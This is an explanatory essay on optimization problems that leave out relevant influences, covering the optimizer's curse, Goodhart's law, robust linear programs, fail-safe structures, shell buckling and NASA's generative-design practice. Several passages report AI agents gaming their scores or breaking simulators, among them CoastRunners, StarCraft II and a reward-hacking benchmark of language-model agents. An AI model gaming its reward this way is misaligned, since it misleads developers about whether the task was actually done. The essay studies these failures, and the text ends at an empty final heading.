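# Hidden openness in supposedly closed optimization problems

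## What it means to treat an optimization problem as closed

An optimization problem is the task of finding the option with the best score from a set of permitted options. Engineers face one when they look for the lightest beam that will carry a floor, and AI developers face one when they train a system to earn as much reward as it can. An *optimizer* is any procedure that carries out the search, such as a design program or an AI agent. The *score*, also called the objective, is the number the optimizer has to raise or lower. Since nobody can build and try every option, the optimizer compares them using a *model* of the world, which may be a set of equations, a simulator, or a body of data.

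People who set an optimization problem usually treat it as closed. They assume that everything that matters is in the model, that the optimizer can act only through the choices they gave it, and that the score measures what they want. A *hidden openness* is an influence, action or outcome that matters but lies outside the problem they assumed was closed. When there is one, the optimizer can return an option that scores very well but fails in use.

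### The parts of a problem, in one bracket

A designer is shaping a steel bracket that holds a pump on a wall. The faces where the bolts go are fixed, and the shape between them is free, so the designer has to choose where to put steel. Designers commonly represent this choice as a density ρ at every point of the available space, from 0 (empty) to 1 (solid). The designer also lists the *load cases*, which are the sets of forces the bracket has to withstand, such as the weight of the pump or the jolt when it starts.

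For the score, the usual candidate is compliance, a measure of how far the part gives way. *End-to-End Quantum Algorithm for Topology Optimization in Structural Mechanics* (2025) defines it as

c(ρ) = ∫ u(ρ, r) · f(r) dr,

where f is the load at point r and u is the displacement there. A low value means a stiff part. Left to itself this score has a trivial best answer, a solid block, so the designer adds a constraint that fixes the fraction of the space that steel may fill. The model is the set of elasticity equations that turn a density and a load into a displacement. Software that produces a part's shape in this way, from stated loads, fixed surfaces, materials and goals, goes by the name of *generative design*.

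This formulation still leaves out a good deal. The product u · f measures movement only in the direction of the load, so it doesn't penalize a bracket for bending sideways. It also has no term for *fatigue*, the growth of cracks under repeated loads that the part could each bear once, although a pump shakes its bracket many times a second. Every formulation has a *boundary* between what it includes and what it assumes away. The structural problem in *Optimization is Not Enough* (2026) uses eighteen numbers, fifteen for the distribution of material and three for its stiffness properties, and the optimizer must treat everything they don't affect as fixed.

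### Three assumptions

An optimization problem is *closed* if its model, permitted actions and score together cover everything that can matter to the outcome, within a stated tolerance. Calling a problem closed therefore assumes three things, any of which can fail while the others hold.

The model must include every influence that could shift the outcome by more than the tolerance. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) describes an underwater robot whose simulator treated every change in sensor readings as a real change in its surroundings. So in the noisy open sea, the robot could replan constantly and drift off course.

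In a closed problem, the optimizer has to act only through the declared choices. A program that designs a bracket may change the density of steel at a point, and the designer assumes it cannot change the list of forces. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprises from machine learning, reports that agents trained to fight battles in the video game StarCraft II broke the game's simulator after researchers had patched an earlier exploit.

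The score also has to track what people want for every solution the search can reach. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, as Dharna and colleagues retell it, an agent circled a lagoon knocking over targets that kept reappearing, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the course. This is an example of *score exploitation*, which means raising the score without delivering what its designers meant it to measure.

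The words "everywhere the search can reach" are the demanding part, and a little algebra shows why. Let S(x) be the score of option x and V(x) its real worth on the same scale, with higher values better. Suppose the two differ by at most ε for every option within reach. If the optimizer returns the top-scoring option x\*, then for any other option y

V(x\*) ≥ S(x\*) − ε ≥ S(y) − ε ≥ V(y) − 2ε,

so the result is at most 2ε worse than the best one available. Now let there be a single reachable option whose score greatly overstates its worth and beats all the others. The optimizer will pick it, and the guarantee is gone, however accurate the score may be for the remaining options. An incomplete model and a badly chosen score both widen the gap between S and V. An undeclared action adds options for which nobody has looked at the gap at all.

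It is not always clear which assumption failed. Dharna and colleagues treat flawed rewards and broken environments separately but say the categories overlap somewhat. They note that the same CoastRunners scoring would probably not have produced the circling if there had been no lagoon or the targets had been laid out differently. Whether a task is closed can also depend on the optimizer. In tests of language-model agents that use tools, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploit rates from 0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A developer who switches to a stronger optimizer therefore needs to judge again whether the task is closed.

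### Other uses of "closed" and "open"

A closed-loop system can still be part of an open problem. In control engineering, a system is closed-loop when its outputs feed back into its inputs, and open-loop when its inputs are independent of its outputs. A thermostat is closed-loop because it measures the temperature of the room it heats. But its problem is still open to influences its designer did not account for. If someone puts a lamp beside it, the thermostat will hold the room at the wrong temperature even though its feedback works perfectly.

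Mathematicians call a program *unbounded* when its score can improve without limit, as when a planner maximizes revenue and forgets to cap output. Solvers detect and report this, but they don't report hidden openness. The bracket problem, for example, still has a finite best answer when fatigue is left out.

Research on *open-ended* AI concerns a different property. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) defines an open-ended system as one that continuously generates artifacts that are novel and learnable for an observer, and contrasts it with systems that optimize a fixed objective. An optimizer with one unchanging score is not open-ended in this sense, but its problem may still be open.

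### Small worlds, ill-structured problems and open systems

The question of when a problem statement may leave out the rest of the world is older than these systems. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first edition 1954) builds a theory of rational choice out of states of the world, acts, and consequences. In the statistician Leonard Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Two states and three acts give six consequences, which make a complete table for those states and acts. But Savage defines a state as a description that leaves out no relevant aspect of the world. Taken literally, this would require a person to choose one policy for a whole life, considering everything that might happen. Savage thought that ridiculous, and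 beyond human power even for a picnic or a game of chess. People therefore confine their attention to a *small world*, and Savage admitted that he could not state criteria for choosing one.

He did show how a small world can mislead someone who reasons inside it without a slip. A car offered as a prize looks like a fixed consequence, yet its worth depends on matters outside the small world, such as whether the owner will get the holiday to drive it on. Let h be the prize, g the alternative, and B some event in the small world. If P is the person's actual probability and E stands for expected value, Savage's result is that choices made within the small world will follow a different probability,

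Q(B) = P(B) · E(h − g | B) / E(h − g).

Q and P agree only if the advantage of the prize is the same on average whether or not B happens. In an invented example, a dry summer has probability 0.5, a convertible is worth 3 in a dry summer and 1 in a wet one, and having no car is worth 0. Then Q is 0.5 × 3 / 2, or 0.75. A person betting for convertibles would act as though a dry summer were three times as likely as a wet one, and no inconsistency among the bets would reveal the error. Savage used the term pseudo-microcosm for a small world that satisfies his axioms, whether or not it gets the probabilities right. He thought the chance of mistaking a bad one for a sound one was remote, but he found no workable test for telling them apart and called that "ground for caution". For an optimizer, this means that checks made inside the problem's boundary provide no evidence about the boundary itself.

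In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the game theorist Ken Binmore (2017) interprets Savage's restriction more strictly than most and complains that later followers apply the theory everywhere. Binmore counts games as small worlds almost by definition, which seems to conflict with Savage's remark about chess. The two views are compatible because closure depends on whether a problem leaves out anything relevant, regardless of how much work it takes to solve. The rules of chess include everything that bears on who wins, so the problem is closed, even though it is far too large for any player to survey.

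Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, deliberately combined these two matters. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, listed six conditions that make a problem well structured. The first is a definite test for solutions and a mechanical way to apply it. Three more require that the solver can represent the start, the goal and the positions between them, the legal moves, and any knowledge it may acquire. If the solution acts on the external world, the representation must also reflect the laws of nature "with complete accuracy". The last condition is that all of this takes a practicable amount of computation. The test, the legal moves and the laws of nature correspond closely to the score, the declared choices and the model. The match has one important gap, since Simon required the test to be definite, and a definite test can still be wrong,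 as the points counter in CoastRunners was.

Hardly any problem meets every condition on Simon's list for being well structured. Proving a theorem avoids the condition about laws of nature because it involves no external world, but a clever prover may bring in knowledge that the original representation could not accommodate. Designing a house fails nearly every condition. Simon notes that Frank Lloyd Wright's roofs often leaked, though presumably he did not design them to. He concluded that problems as the world presents them are ill structured, and become well structured only when somebody formalizes them for a solver. This did not trouble him, because an architect or a robot works at each moment on some well-structured piece and revises the representation as memory or the surroundings supply something new. That works only if the new information arrives in time to be used. Simon himself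 noted that a move in a real game of chess is irrevocable, unlike a move in analysis, and putting a bracket into service is more like making a move in a real game.

In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued that a proposition can be proved true only in a closed system, and that natural systems are never closed. They were writing about the computer models behind public decisions such as where to bury nuclear waste. A groundwater model, for example, needs values for the rock in every cell of its grid, and nobody can measure them all. Averaging over a cell also discards whatever happens at a finer scale, and the measurements themselves rest on further assumptions. Two errors may also cancel, so that a faulty model matches the observations. Agreement with data can therefore confirm a model to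 some degree but never prove it true. They cite a review of five studies that rechecked models previously accepted as validated. None of the models had predicted the future accurately, either because they misrepresented the system or because conditions changed in ways the modelers had not foreseen.

Some people who test models don't accept so bleak a verdict. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some writers call validation essential while others call it impossible. Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, argue that engineers can check with high confidence whether code solves its equations correctly, and that the main difficulty is showing that the equations describe the physical events. Oreskes and colleagues similarly allow that the purely mathematical components of a model may be verifiable.

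The three older texts disagree mainly about where openness comes from. For Savage and Simon, much of it comes from the limits of the reasoner, who cannot look at everything at once, so a more powerful reasoner would face less of it. For Oreskes and her colleagues, it comes from missing access to the world, and more computing power does not provide measurements of the rock. Both kinds exist, but an AI optimizer does not escape the second kind by being more capable.

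If nothing physical can be strictly closed, the word "closed" is useful only with stated limits. These include the tolerance and the model's *validity range*, the conditions under which somebody has checked it against reality. The hydrologist C. F. Tsang had similarly proposed validating models for a specific process, site or range of application, while noting that the range depends on how accurate a result the user demands. Oreskes and colleagues asked in reply who decides what accuracy is acceptable. For a bracket, the person responsible for the pump decides. Whether almost all real domains are too rich to count as closed even within these limits is a separate question.

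### Why a wrong judgement can be dangerous

*Autonomous optimization* is optimization whose results take effect without a person approving each one. People tend to allow it first where a domain looks bounded, which is reasonable because a reviewer adds little besides cost in a closed problem. Dharna and colleagues list data centres, fusion reactor plasma and computer chip design among the areas where trained systems have already been used.

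The belief that a problem is closed shapes how it is stated and also justifies dropping the review, so the same mistake can introduce a defect and remove the check that would probably have caught it. Suppose a designer overlooks a load case in one bracket out of a hundred, and a reviewing engineer catches nine in ten of these omissions. One bracket in a thousand then goes out defective. If the designer skips the review, confident that the list of loads is complete, the rate rises to one in a hundred.

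In a related argument about catastrophic risk, the essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* argues that a system that cannot improve itself from its own results needs somebody else to improve it, which gives a human an occasion to apply judgement. The essay compares a nuclear "dead hand", which launches by itself, with a system in which a person makes the final decision. It proposes limits on AI that modifies its own behaviour without a human in the loop, but concedes that the line is hard to draw. One reader objected that factories have run self-adjusting controllers, some with neural networks in them, since the mid-1990s. This is a good objection to a blanket ban, but the same reader explains that engineers restrict the rate, direction and size of every adjustment those controllers make, so the factory's safety does not depend entirely on its model being complete. Hidden openness becomes catastrophic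 only where the damage is large and arrives before anyone can notice and reverse it. An error that sets a boat on fire in a video game does no real harm, but the same error might do great damage if the optimizer controlled a reactor and no one was watching.

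## Why optimization finds what the model leaves out

A model can describe ordinary designs well and still be wrong about the one an optimizer returns, because overestimating a design's performance makes the optimizer more likely to choose it, just as real merit does. This can happen even when the optimizer works correctly and the model has no overall bias. Engineers have studied three other mechanisms that add to the problem. The best solutions tend to lie exactly on the limits the designer set, efficient designs leave out capacity that the model gives no reason to keep, and small flaws can greatly weaken thin structures shaped for maximum strength.

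### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a designer scores n equally good brackets. Each score has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s, so no single score is biased. But picking the highest score introduces an upward bias, because it picks the score with the highest error. The expected error of that score is m(n) · s, where m(n) is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This average is 0.85 for three brackets, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand, so the top-scoring bracket of a thousand will seem better than it is by 3.24s on average.

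The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. It weakens as the options' true values move further apart, because the best option is then more likely to be chosen. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the expected disappointment for three options as 0.85 standard errors when they are equally good, 0.54 when they lie one standard error apart, and 0.07 when they lie three apart. Their original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation, which made the curse seem to weaken faster than it does.

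The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let the true values V vary normally with standard deviation t, and let each score be S = V + e, where e is the error. The scores then have standard deviation √(s² + t²), so the top one lies on average m(n) · √(s² + t²) above the mean. For normal variables, the expected share of error in any such excess is s²/(s² + t²). Multiplying the two gives

expected error at the top = m(n) · s² / √(s² + t²),

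expected true gain = m(n) · t² / √(s² + t²).

With s = t = 1 and a thousand options, the winner scores 4.58 above average, of which 2.29 is real and 2.29 is error. Searching more options raises both amounts by the same proportion. Their ratio depends on t, the extent to which the options really differ. In a mature field, where all the remaining candidates are about equally good, most of an apparent improvement will be error.

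The online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that a designer who knows s and t can correct for the problem by shrinking each score toward the average by the factor t²/(s² + t²). When all the errors have the same spread, this lowers the designer's expectations without changing the ranking. When the spreads differ, it can change the choice. One reader of the essay imagined ten labelled boxes of gold coins. The first is correctly labelled 50. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but their labels have large random errors and range from 36 to 60. Anyone who takes the box marked 60 gets five fewer coins than the first box holds. A design unlike anything previously tested resembles one of the nine mislabelled boxes, because nobody has checked the model's accuracy for similar designs. Other readers pointed out that the remedy still depends on prior knowledge of the values and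 the errors, which a designer who has overlooked an influence will not have.

The curse can also persist when a model predicts fresh data accurately. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines 55 *Management Science* articles that estimate a model from data, use it to optimize a decision and report the improvement. All but two relied on a model's predictions to judge the new decisions, and 35 used the same model that had produced those decisions. Many defended this by citing the model's accuracy on fresh data. But such data come from past decisions, so accuracy on them doesn't establish that the model is accurate for the different decisions the optimizer makes.

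To see how large the illusory gains could get, Bastani and colleagues simulated a real problem, assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still produced estimated gains of around 60 percent, within the range of 22 to 75 percent that published studies had estimated for the real problem. They also show that training a second model on separate data for the evaluation doesn't fix this, because both models can have the same systematic errors. These results don't prove that the real assignments achieved nothing. One of the teams behind the published estimates has begun to measure the gains without a model, and its preliminary results look promising.

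### Goodhart's law and heavy tails

The optimizer's curse is one form of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's version is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes of the collapse. The optimizer's curse is the "regressional" kind. In the "extremal" kind, selection moves outside the model's validity range, into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limits. In the "causal" kind, acting on the measure changes the relationship, as when a planner who sites windmills by measured wind speed builds so many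 that they slow the wind. The "adversarial" kind requires other people. The paper's example is the story, perhaps a legend, that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

How much harm optimization does depends heavily on the largest errors. A distribution has *heavy tails* if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. If errors and true values are both normal, a very high score T probably contains some of each, in the proportions s² to t², because an extreme amount of either one alone would be far rarer. The result is different if the probability of an error or a true value of size x falls off as exp(−√x). Splitting T into equal halves then gives an exponent of −2√(T/2), or about −1.41√T, while putting all of T into one component gives −√T, which is far more likely. A very high score is therefore nearly always all true value or all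 error, and if the errors have the heavier tail, it is nearly always error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study a measure that equals the true goal plus an independent error. They examine whether a higher measure still goes with a higher goal among the top-scoring options. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, this correlation fades extremely slowly as the selection narrows. When the goal is bounded and the error has an exponential tail, the goal eventually stops improving but does not get worse, which they call weak Goodhart. When the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, the goal first rises with the measure and then falls back toward the average it would have without optimization, which they call strong Goodhart.

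The type of error makes a very large difference even when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 over all the options. With normal errors, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximate formula, the two stay usefully linked until the optimizer is choosing the best option in about 50 billion. With power-law errors, they warn, selecting more narrowly than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These thresholds are rough and apply to a bounded goal. If the goal has heavier tails than the error, the measure gets better as the optimizer selects more narrowly.

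Heavy tails can come from the optimizer's own effect on its surroundings. In a toy simulation of content recommendation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang sampled 100,000 versions of an algorithm and ranked them by a measure that underestimated how easily users become addicted to what they see. Although the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, the version it ranked highest scored only 986 on that goal, while the best version scored 56,539.

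All but the simulation assume that errors are independent of true value, and critics have attacked this assumption. One reader of the essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* argued that a measure typically fails because it behaves differently in unfamiliar conditions. A smiling face, for example, is normally good evidence of a happy person, but not in a world full of artificial faces. The essay's writers replied that such failures probably matter more overall, but that they had wanted to show that bad outcomes are possible even without them. They developed the essay into *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper on language models that learn from a reward model, which is a program trained to predict human ratings. *Catastrophic Goodhart* found that the errors of the reward models it tested were consistent with light tails. This is reassuring for those models, though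 the writers expect that future sources of reward could be worse.

### Solutions on the edge of the permitted set

Designers express many requirements as constraints, such as a limit on stress or a minimum output. In a *linear program*, the score and all the constraints are weighted sums of the choices. Such a problem normally has a best solution at a corner of the permitted set, where several constraints are met with no slack. Without slack, even small errors in a constraint's weights matter. If those errors are equally likely in either direction, the solution will violate the true constraint half the time. If ten such constraints have independent errors, the solution will satisfy all ten only about once in a thousand times.

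The violation can be large. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009) examine one constraint in PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from NETLIB, a standard library of test problems. The constraint requires a weighted sum to reach at least 23.4, and the optimal solution meets it exactly. But the sum is the small difference between a positive term of about 104,958 and negative terms that total about 104,935. Most of the weights, such as −15.79081, describe physical processes or forecasts and are probably accurate to three or four digits at best. An error of 0.1 percent in the negative terms changes the sum by about 105, so the solution can miss the requirement by as much as 450 percent of its value. Random errors of up to 0.1 percent violate the constraint half the time, and by more than 150 percent in 18 percent of cases.

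PILOT4 was the worst case among the 90 NETLIB problems tested in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000), which perturbed the uncertain weights by 0.01 percent. In 13 of the problems, the optimal solution then violated some constraint by more than 50 percent. In six of those 13, the violation exceeded 100 percent, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000 percent. Better data would not fully remove such violations, because building a solution imprecisely has the same effect as getting its weights wrong.

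To avoid this, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski also looked for the best solution that satisfied the constraints for all weights within 0.1 percent of their stated values. In every problem, the score got worse by less than 1 percent. Because the problem statement didn't reward protection against small errors in the weights, the ordinary optimizer had given it up for a trivial improvement in the score.

### Efficiency and spare capacity

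Engineers traditionally protect a structure by making it stronger than their calculations require. Ben-Tal and colleagues put the usual increase in safety-related dimensions at 30 to 50 percent for something like a railway bridge. An optimizer that minimizes weight will remove this margin, along with any second path for a load that one path can carry alone, unless a constraint requires them.

*Fail-safe topology optimization* (Zhou and Fleury, 2016) shows this with a truss of three bars that meet at one joint. The middle bar is vertical, the outer two slope at 45 degrees on either side of it, and a horizontal force pulls on the joint. Because of the symmetry, the joint moves only sideways, so the middle bar carries no force. An optimizer that minimizes compliance with a fixed volume of material therefore removes it. The resulting cross-sections are 7.07, 0 and 7.07, with a compliance of 47.60.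 If either remaining bar breaks, the other can't hold the joint in place.

Zhou and Fleury then changed the problem. They let C₁, C₂ and C₃ be the compliances of the truss with the first, second or third bar missing, and had the program

minimize max(C₁, C₂, C₃)

with the same volume. Now all three bars get a cross-section of 5.22. The undamaged truss has a compliance of 64.42, so it gives way about 35 percent more than the ordinary optimum. With an outer bar missing the figure rises to 174.00, but the truss still carries the load. Here protection has a substantial price, unlike in the linear programs, and a designer might reasonably refuse to pay it for a part whose failure does no harm.

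A solid part has no separate bars to remove, at least until the optimizer has shaped it, so Zhou and Fleury's method deletes a cube of material at one place after another and requires the rest to perform acceptably each time. Aircraft designers have long required something similar. Under one widely used handbook, a structure with a single failed member must support 80 to 100 percent of the greatest load expected in service. Zhou and Fleury consider this *fail-safe* principle probably the most important single reason flying is so safe. They mention the Airbus A380 that landed safely in 2010 after an engine burst and severely damaged its structure and control systems. Somebody must still choose the size of the cube, and the test does not cover larger damage.

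Jean Carlson, a physicist, and John Doyle, a control theorist, gave a more general account in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (1999). Their term describes systems that design or evolution has tuned to withstand particular disturbances efficiently. Such systems are unusually fragile to other disturbances. In one of their models, a planner places firebreaks in a forest according to where sparks usually fall. The planner can then grow trees densely and lose few of them to fire, but will lose many more if the sparks start falling elsewhere.

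Optimizing for assumed probabilities can increase losses when those probabilities are wrong. Suppose that a fire starts in a region with probability p and causes a loss of 1/r, where r is the amount of protection the region has. With a fixed total of protection, the expected loss is smallest when r is proportional to √p. For two regions with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 and one unit of protection in total, the optimal plan gives the first region 0.909 units and the second 0.091, for an expected loss of 1.20. An even split would lose 2.00. If the two probabilities are swapped, the expected loss under the original plan rises to 10.85, while the even split still loses 2.00. The original plan does worse than the even split once the second region's share of fires exceeds about 9 percent.

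The rare fires are also the large ones. In this example, a fire in the neglected region destroys ten times as much as one in the protected region. With many regions, the same rule makes the probability of a fire in a region proportional to 1/(loss)², a power law. Optimization can therefore produce the heavy tails that make the highest scores unreliable.

### Small flaws in thin structures

A thin cylinder under compression holds its shape up to a certain load and then buckles suddenly. The classical formula for the stress at which this happens is

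σ = E h / (R √(3(1 − ν²))),

where E is the stiffness of the material, h the wall thickness, R the radius, and ν Poisson's ratio, which describes how much a material thins when stretched. As *The buckling load of cylindrical shells under axial compression* (2022) recounts, Lorenz derived it in 1911 and Timoshenko independently in 1914, and mathematicians have since proved it rigorously for perfect cylinders under perfectly even loads. For a steel cylinder with a radius a thousand times its wall thickness, it gives about 127 megapascals.

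In careful laboratory tests, compressed cylinders, and spheres under outside pressure, collapsed at about a quarter of the classical load (Thompson 2014, *Advances in Shell Buckling*). The shortfall grows as the wall gets thinner. According to *Quantified 'shock sensitivity' above the Maxwell load* (2013), classical buckling loads are proportional to thickness, but measured ones vary with thickness to the power 1.5. Halving the wall thickness should halve the buckling stress, but in practice it cuts the stress by nearly two thirds. The classical formula is therefore least accurate for the thinnest walls, which are the ones an optimizer selects when it uses the formula to minimize weight.

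The Dutch engineer Warner Koiter explained the shortfall in a thesis of 1945. A perfect shell is an idealization, and small departures from its shape can greatly reduce its strength. A simplified version of Koiter's theory follows a single buckle of depth q in a structure with an initial imperfection of size ξ. Let λ be the load divided by the classical load. In structures that weaken more readily when they buckle one way than the other, the load that balances a buckle of depth q is approximately

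λ = 1 − a q − ξ/q,

where a is a positive constant. The greatest load the structure can carry is the maximum of this expression, which occurs at q = √(ξ/a), so

λ_max = 1 − 2 √(a ξ).

If the structure weakens equally in both directions, a q² term replaces the a q term, and the loss of strength is proportional to ξ to the power 2/3. Both curves are vertical at ξ = 0, so the smallest imperfections reduce strength the most relative to their size. In the a q case with a = 1, an imperfection of 0.0001 reduces strength by 2 percent, and one of 0.01 reduces it by 20 percent.

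These formulas hold only for small imperfections, but experiments and larger calculations support the same conclusion. *Shock-Sensitivity in Shell-Like Structures* (2015) reports that a dent half as deep as a sphere's wall is thick can reduce the buckling pressure to about a fifth of the classical value. *The most severe imperfection governs the buckling strength* (2024) finds that when a hemisphere has many defects, the deepest one determines when it buckles. A good average finish therefore offers little protection. Few people read Koiter's thesis at first because it was in Dutch, and Thompson completed a doctorate on spherical shells in 1961 without knowing of it.

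An optimizer can also create a fragile structure rather than inherit one. A panel with stiffening ribs may fail because the whole panel bows or because the skin between the ribs ripples. Moving material from the skin to the ribs raises the load at which the panel bows and lowers the load at which the skin ripples. A program that maximizes the lower of these two loads will usually stop where they are equal, and no material seems wasted. But two buckling patterns at the same load can reinforce each other, which may make the structure far more sensitive to imperfections than either pattern would alone. Thompson warned of this in *Optimization as a Generator of Structural Instability* (1972). A model that assumes a perfect structure is therefore least reliable at the optimum it produces.

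Aerodynamics has a similar case that doesn't involve buckling. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization* (1998), Mark Drela used an optimizer to reduce the drag of a wing section at a single flight condition. Drag fell there but rose at nearby conditions. When Drela added a few more conditions, the optimizer tended to reduce drag at those conditions by putting small bumps in the surface. A wing has to work over a continuous range of speeds and angles, but the score included only a few points in that range.

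### When a flawed model still gives a real gain

Optimizing against an imperfect model can still be useful. If the errors are normal and independent, the formula gives a positive expected true gain whenever t is above zero. Suppose the errors are three times as large as the real differences among a thousand options. The winner will score about 10.2 standard deviations of true value above average, but only about 1.0 of that will be real. The designer should not believe the score, but one standard deviation of real improvement may still be worth having. In practice, the winner should be compared with the design already in use. If that design is two standard deviations above average, replacing it with the winner would on average be a loss.

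Engineering experience supports the moderate view. Zhou and Fleury note that manufacturers successfully used topology optimization to develop the Airbus A380 and A350 and the Boeing 787, even though the method could not yet practically account for fail-safe requirements. The robust linear programs performed almost as well as the fragile ones. In these cases the optimizer was useful, and people supplied what the problem statement left out.

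The disagreement is sharper over highly capable AI. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, in its formal setting, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a flawed score will cause a catastrophe unless the score contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. It also proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' law. However little information is available, some flawed score would improve on the present state of affairs if the agent's capabilities were constrained enough. The law establishes that such a score exists, but does not by itself identify the score or how tight the constraint must be.

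In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that training always leaves some gap between what developers intend and what a system does. Without a mathematical description of that gap, they write, developers cannot tell in advance whether it is the kind that becomes harmful under strong optimization. They therefore call for a limit on the optimization of general-purpose AI.

Their argument is strongest where the true goal is hard to measure and mistakes are hard to undo, as may be the case for a system meant to satisfy human preferences in general. It is much weaker for a bracket, because the designer can start from a part that already works, change it a little, build the result and load it until it breaks. If the score keeps rising while the measured strength falls, the designer has found the turning point and can go back to the previous version.

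## How a generative-design problem is specified, and what the specification omits

Generative-design software for mechanical parts usually relies on *topology optimization*, a method for determining where in a permitted volume to put material and where to leave holes. The calculation is mature. Most of an engineer's effort goes into stating the problem, and an omission at that stage stays in the result unless a later check catches it.

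### Topology optimization step by step

The program first divides the permitted volume into small cells, called finite elements, and gives each cell e its own density ρ_e from 0 to 1. A manufacturer can't easily make a cell that is half steel, so the most common method, SIMP (solid isotropic material with penalization), makes intermediate densities a poor bargain. It sets the stiffness of each cell to

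E_e = E_min + (E_max − E_min) ρ_e^p,

where E_max is the stiffness of the solid material, E_min is a tiny value that keeps the equations solvable in empty regions, and p is the penalty exponent. With p = 3, a common choice, a half-dense cell uses half the material but provides only about an eighth of the stiffness. The optimizer therefore does better by filling some cells and emptying others.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TO-Master*, give the standard problem as

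minimize J(ρ) = FᵀU

subject to K(ρ)U = F,

Σ ρ_e v_e / Σ v_e ≤ V_f,

0 ≤ ρ_e ≤ 1 for every cell.

F lists the forces at the corners of the cells, and U lists the displacements there. K is the stiffness matrix, which the program assembles from the values of E_e. v_e is the volume of cell e, and V_f is the permitted fraction of material. J is the compliance, as for the pump bracket, but here it is a sum instead of an integral.

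At each step the program solves K(ρ)U = F for the displacements. It then works out how the compliance would change if a cell became slightly denser. For fixed forces the answer is

∂J/∂ρ_e = −Uᵀ (∂K/∂ρ_e) U.

Adding material to a cell never makes the part less stiff. It adds a lot of stiffness where the cell stores a lot of elastic energy and almost none where the cell stores little. The program moves material from low-energy cells to high-energy ones, solves again, and repeats until the design stops changing. It also averages each cell's density with those of its neighbors within a set radius, because otherwise the shape would depend on the size of the cells.

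With several load cases, the score becomes the sum of their compliances, so a load that nobody listed has no influence on the shape.

Compliance also says little about strength. It adds up over the whole part, so a sharp peak of stress in a few cells barely alters it, even though that may be where the part breaks. The program that Lin and colleagues describe can limit stress as well. The highest stress is awkward to differentiate because it jumps from cell to cell, so the program uses a smooth substitute,

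P = [Σ (σ_e / σ_allow)^12]^(1/12),

where σ_e is the average stress in a cell, adjusted for density, and σ_allow is the permitted stress. The twelfth power makes the highest stresses dominate. The substitute is inexact: a thousand cells exactly at the limit give P = 1.78 instead of 1, so the program rescales P as it goes. Averaging within each cell still hides any peak smaller than a cell.

### A worked specification from NASA

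NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center designs brackets and instrument mounts this way and calls the results Evolved Structures. McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* explains how engineers there turn a list of requirements into a problem for Fusion 360, a commercial design program.

The engineer begins with *preserves*, the solid pieces that must appear in the finished part. The guide recommends surrounding a bolt hole with a preserve three bolt diameters across and one diameter thick. *Obstacles* are volumes that must stay empty, such as the path of a light beam or the space for a bolt, its washer and the tool that tightens it. The hole needs an obstacle too, or the program will probably fill it in.

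Each component that the part supports becomes a point mass at its center of gravity. To find the launch load, the engineer adds up these masses, allows 20 percent more for the part itself, and looks up an acceleration in a table. The guide's example has components of 5 and 10 kg:

(5 kg + 10 kg) × 1.2 = 18 kg, which gives about 32 g,

or 32 times the acceleration of gravity. At that acceleration the two components load the bracket as heavily as 480 kg would at rest.

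The guide specifies a separate load case along each of the three axes, although the table's accelerations may act in any direction. In a linear analysis, the same acceleration along a diagonal can produce up to √3, or 1.73, times the largest single-axis stress. The recommended starting safety factor of 2.0 to 3.0 covers much of this increase. A part that only just met 2.0 would have a factor of about 1.15 in the worst diagonal case, below the 1.25 that NASA generally requires against permanent bending. Parts designed this way usually have low stresses, so few are likely to be that close to the limit.

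The usual goal is the stiffest part for a given mass. A first mass target is 20 percent of the supported mass, here 3 kg, and the engineer can sometimes reduce it to 5 percent. McClelland advises adjusting the target until the design "looks good" to an experienced engineer. The last choice is the manufacturing method, which restricts the shape to what a milling cutter can reach or a printer can build.

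Even when every load is listed, the program sometimes leaves a component attached to nothing if another component loads the structure more than ten times as heavily, presumably because supporting the smaller load hardly improves the score. One of the guide's remedies is to exaggerate the smaller load.

### Checks after optimization

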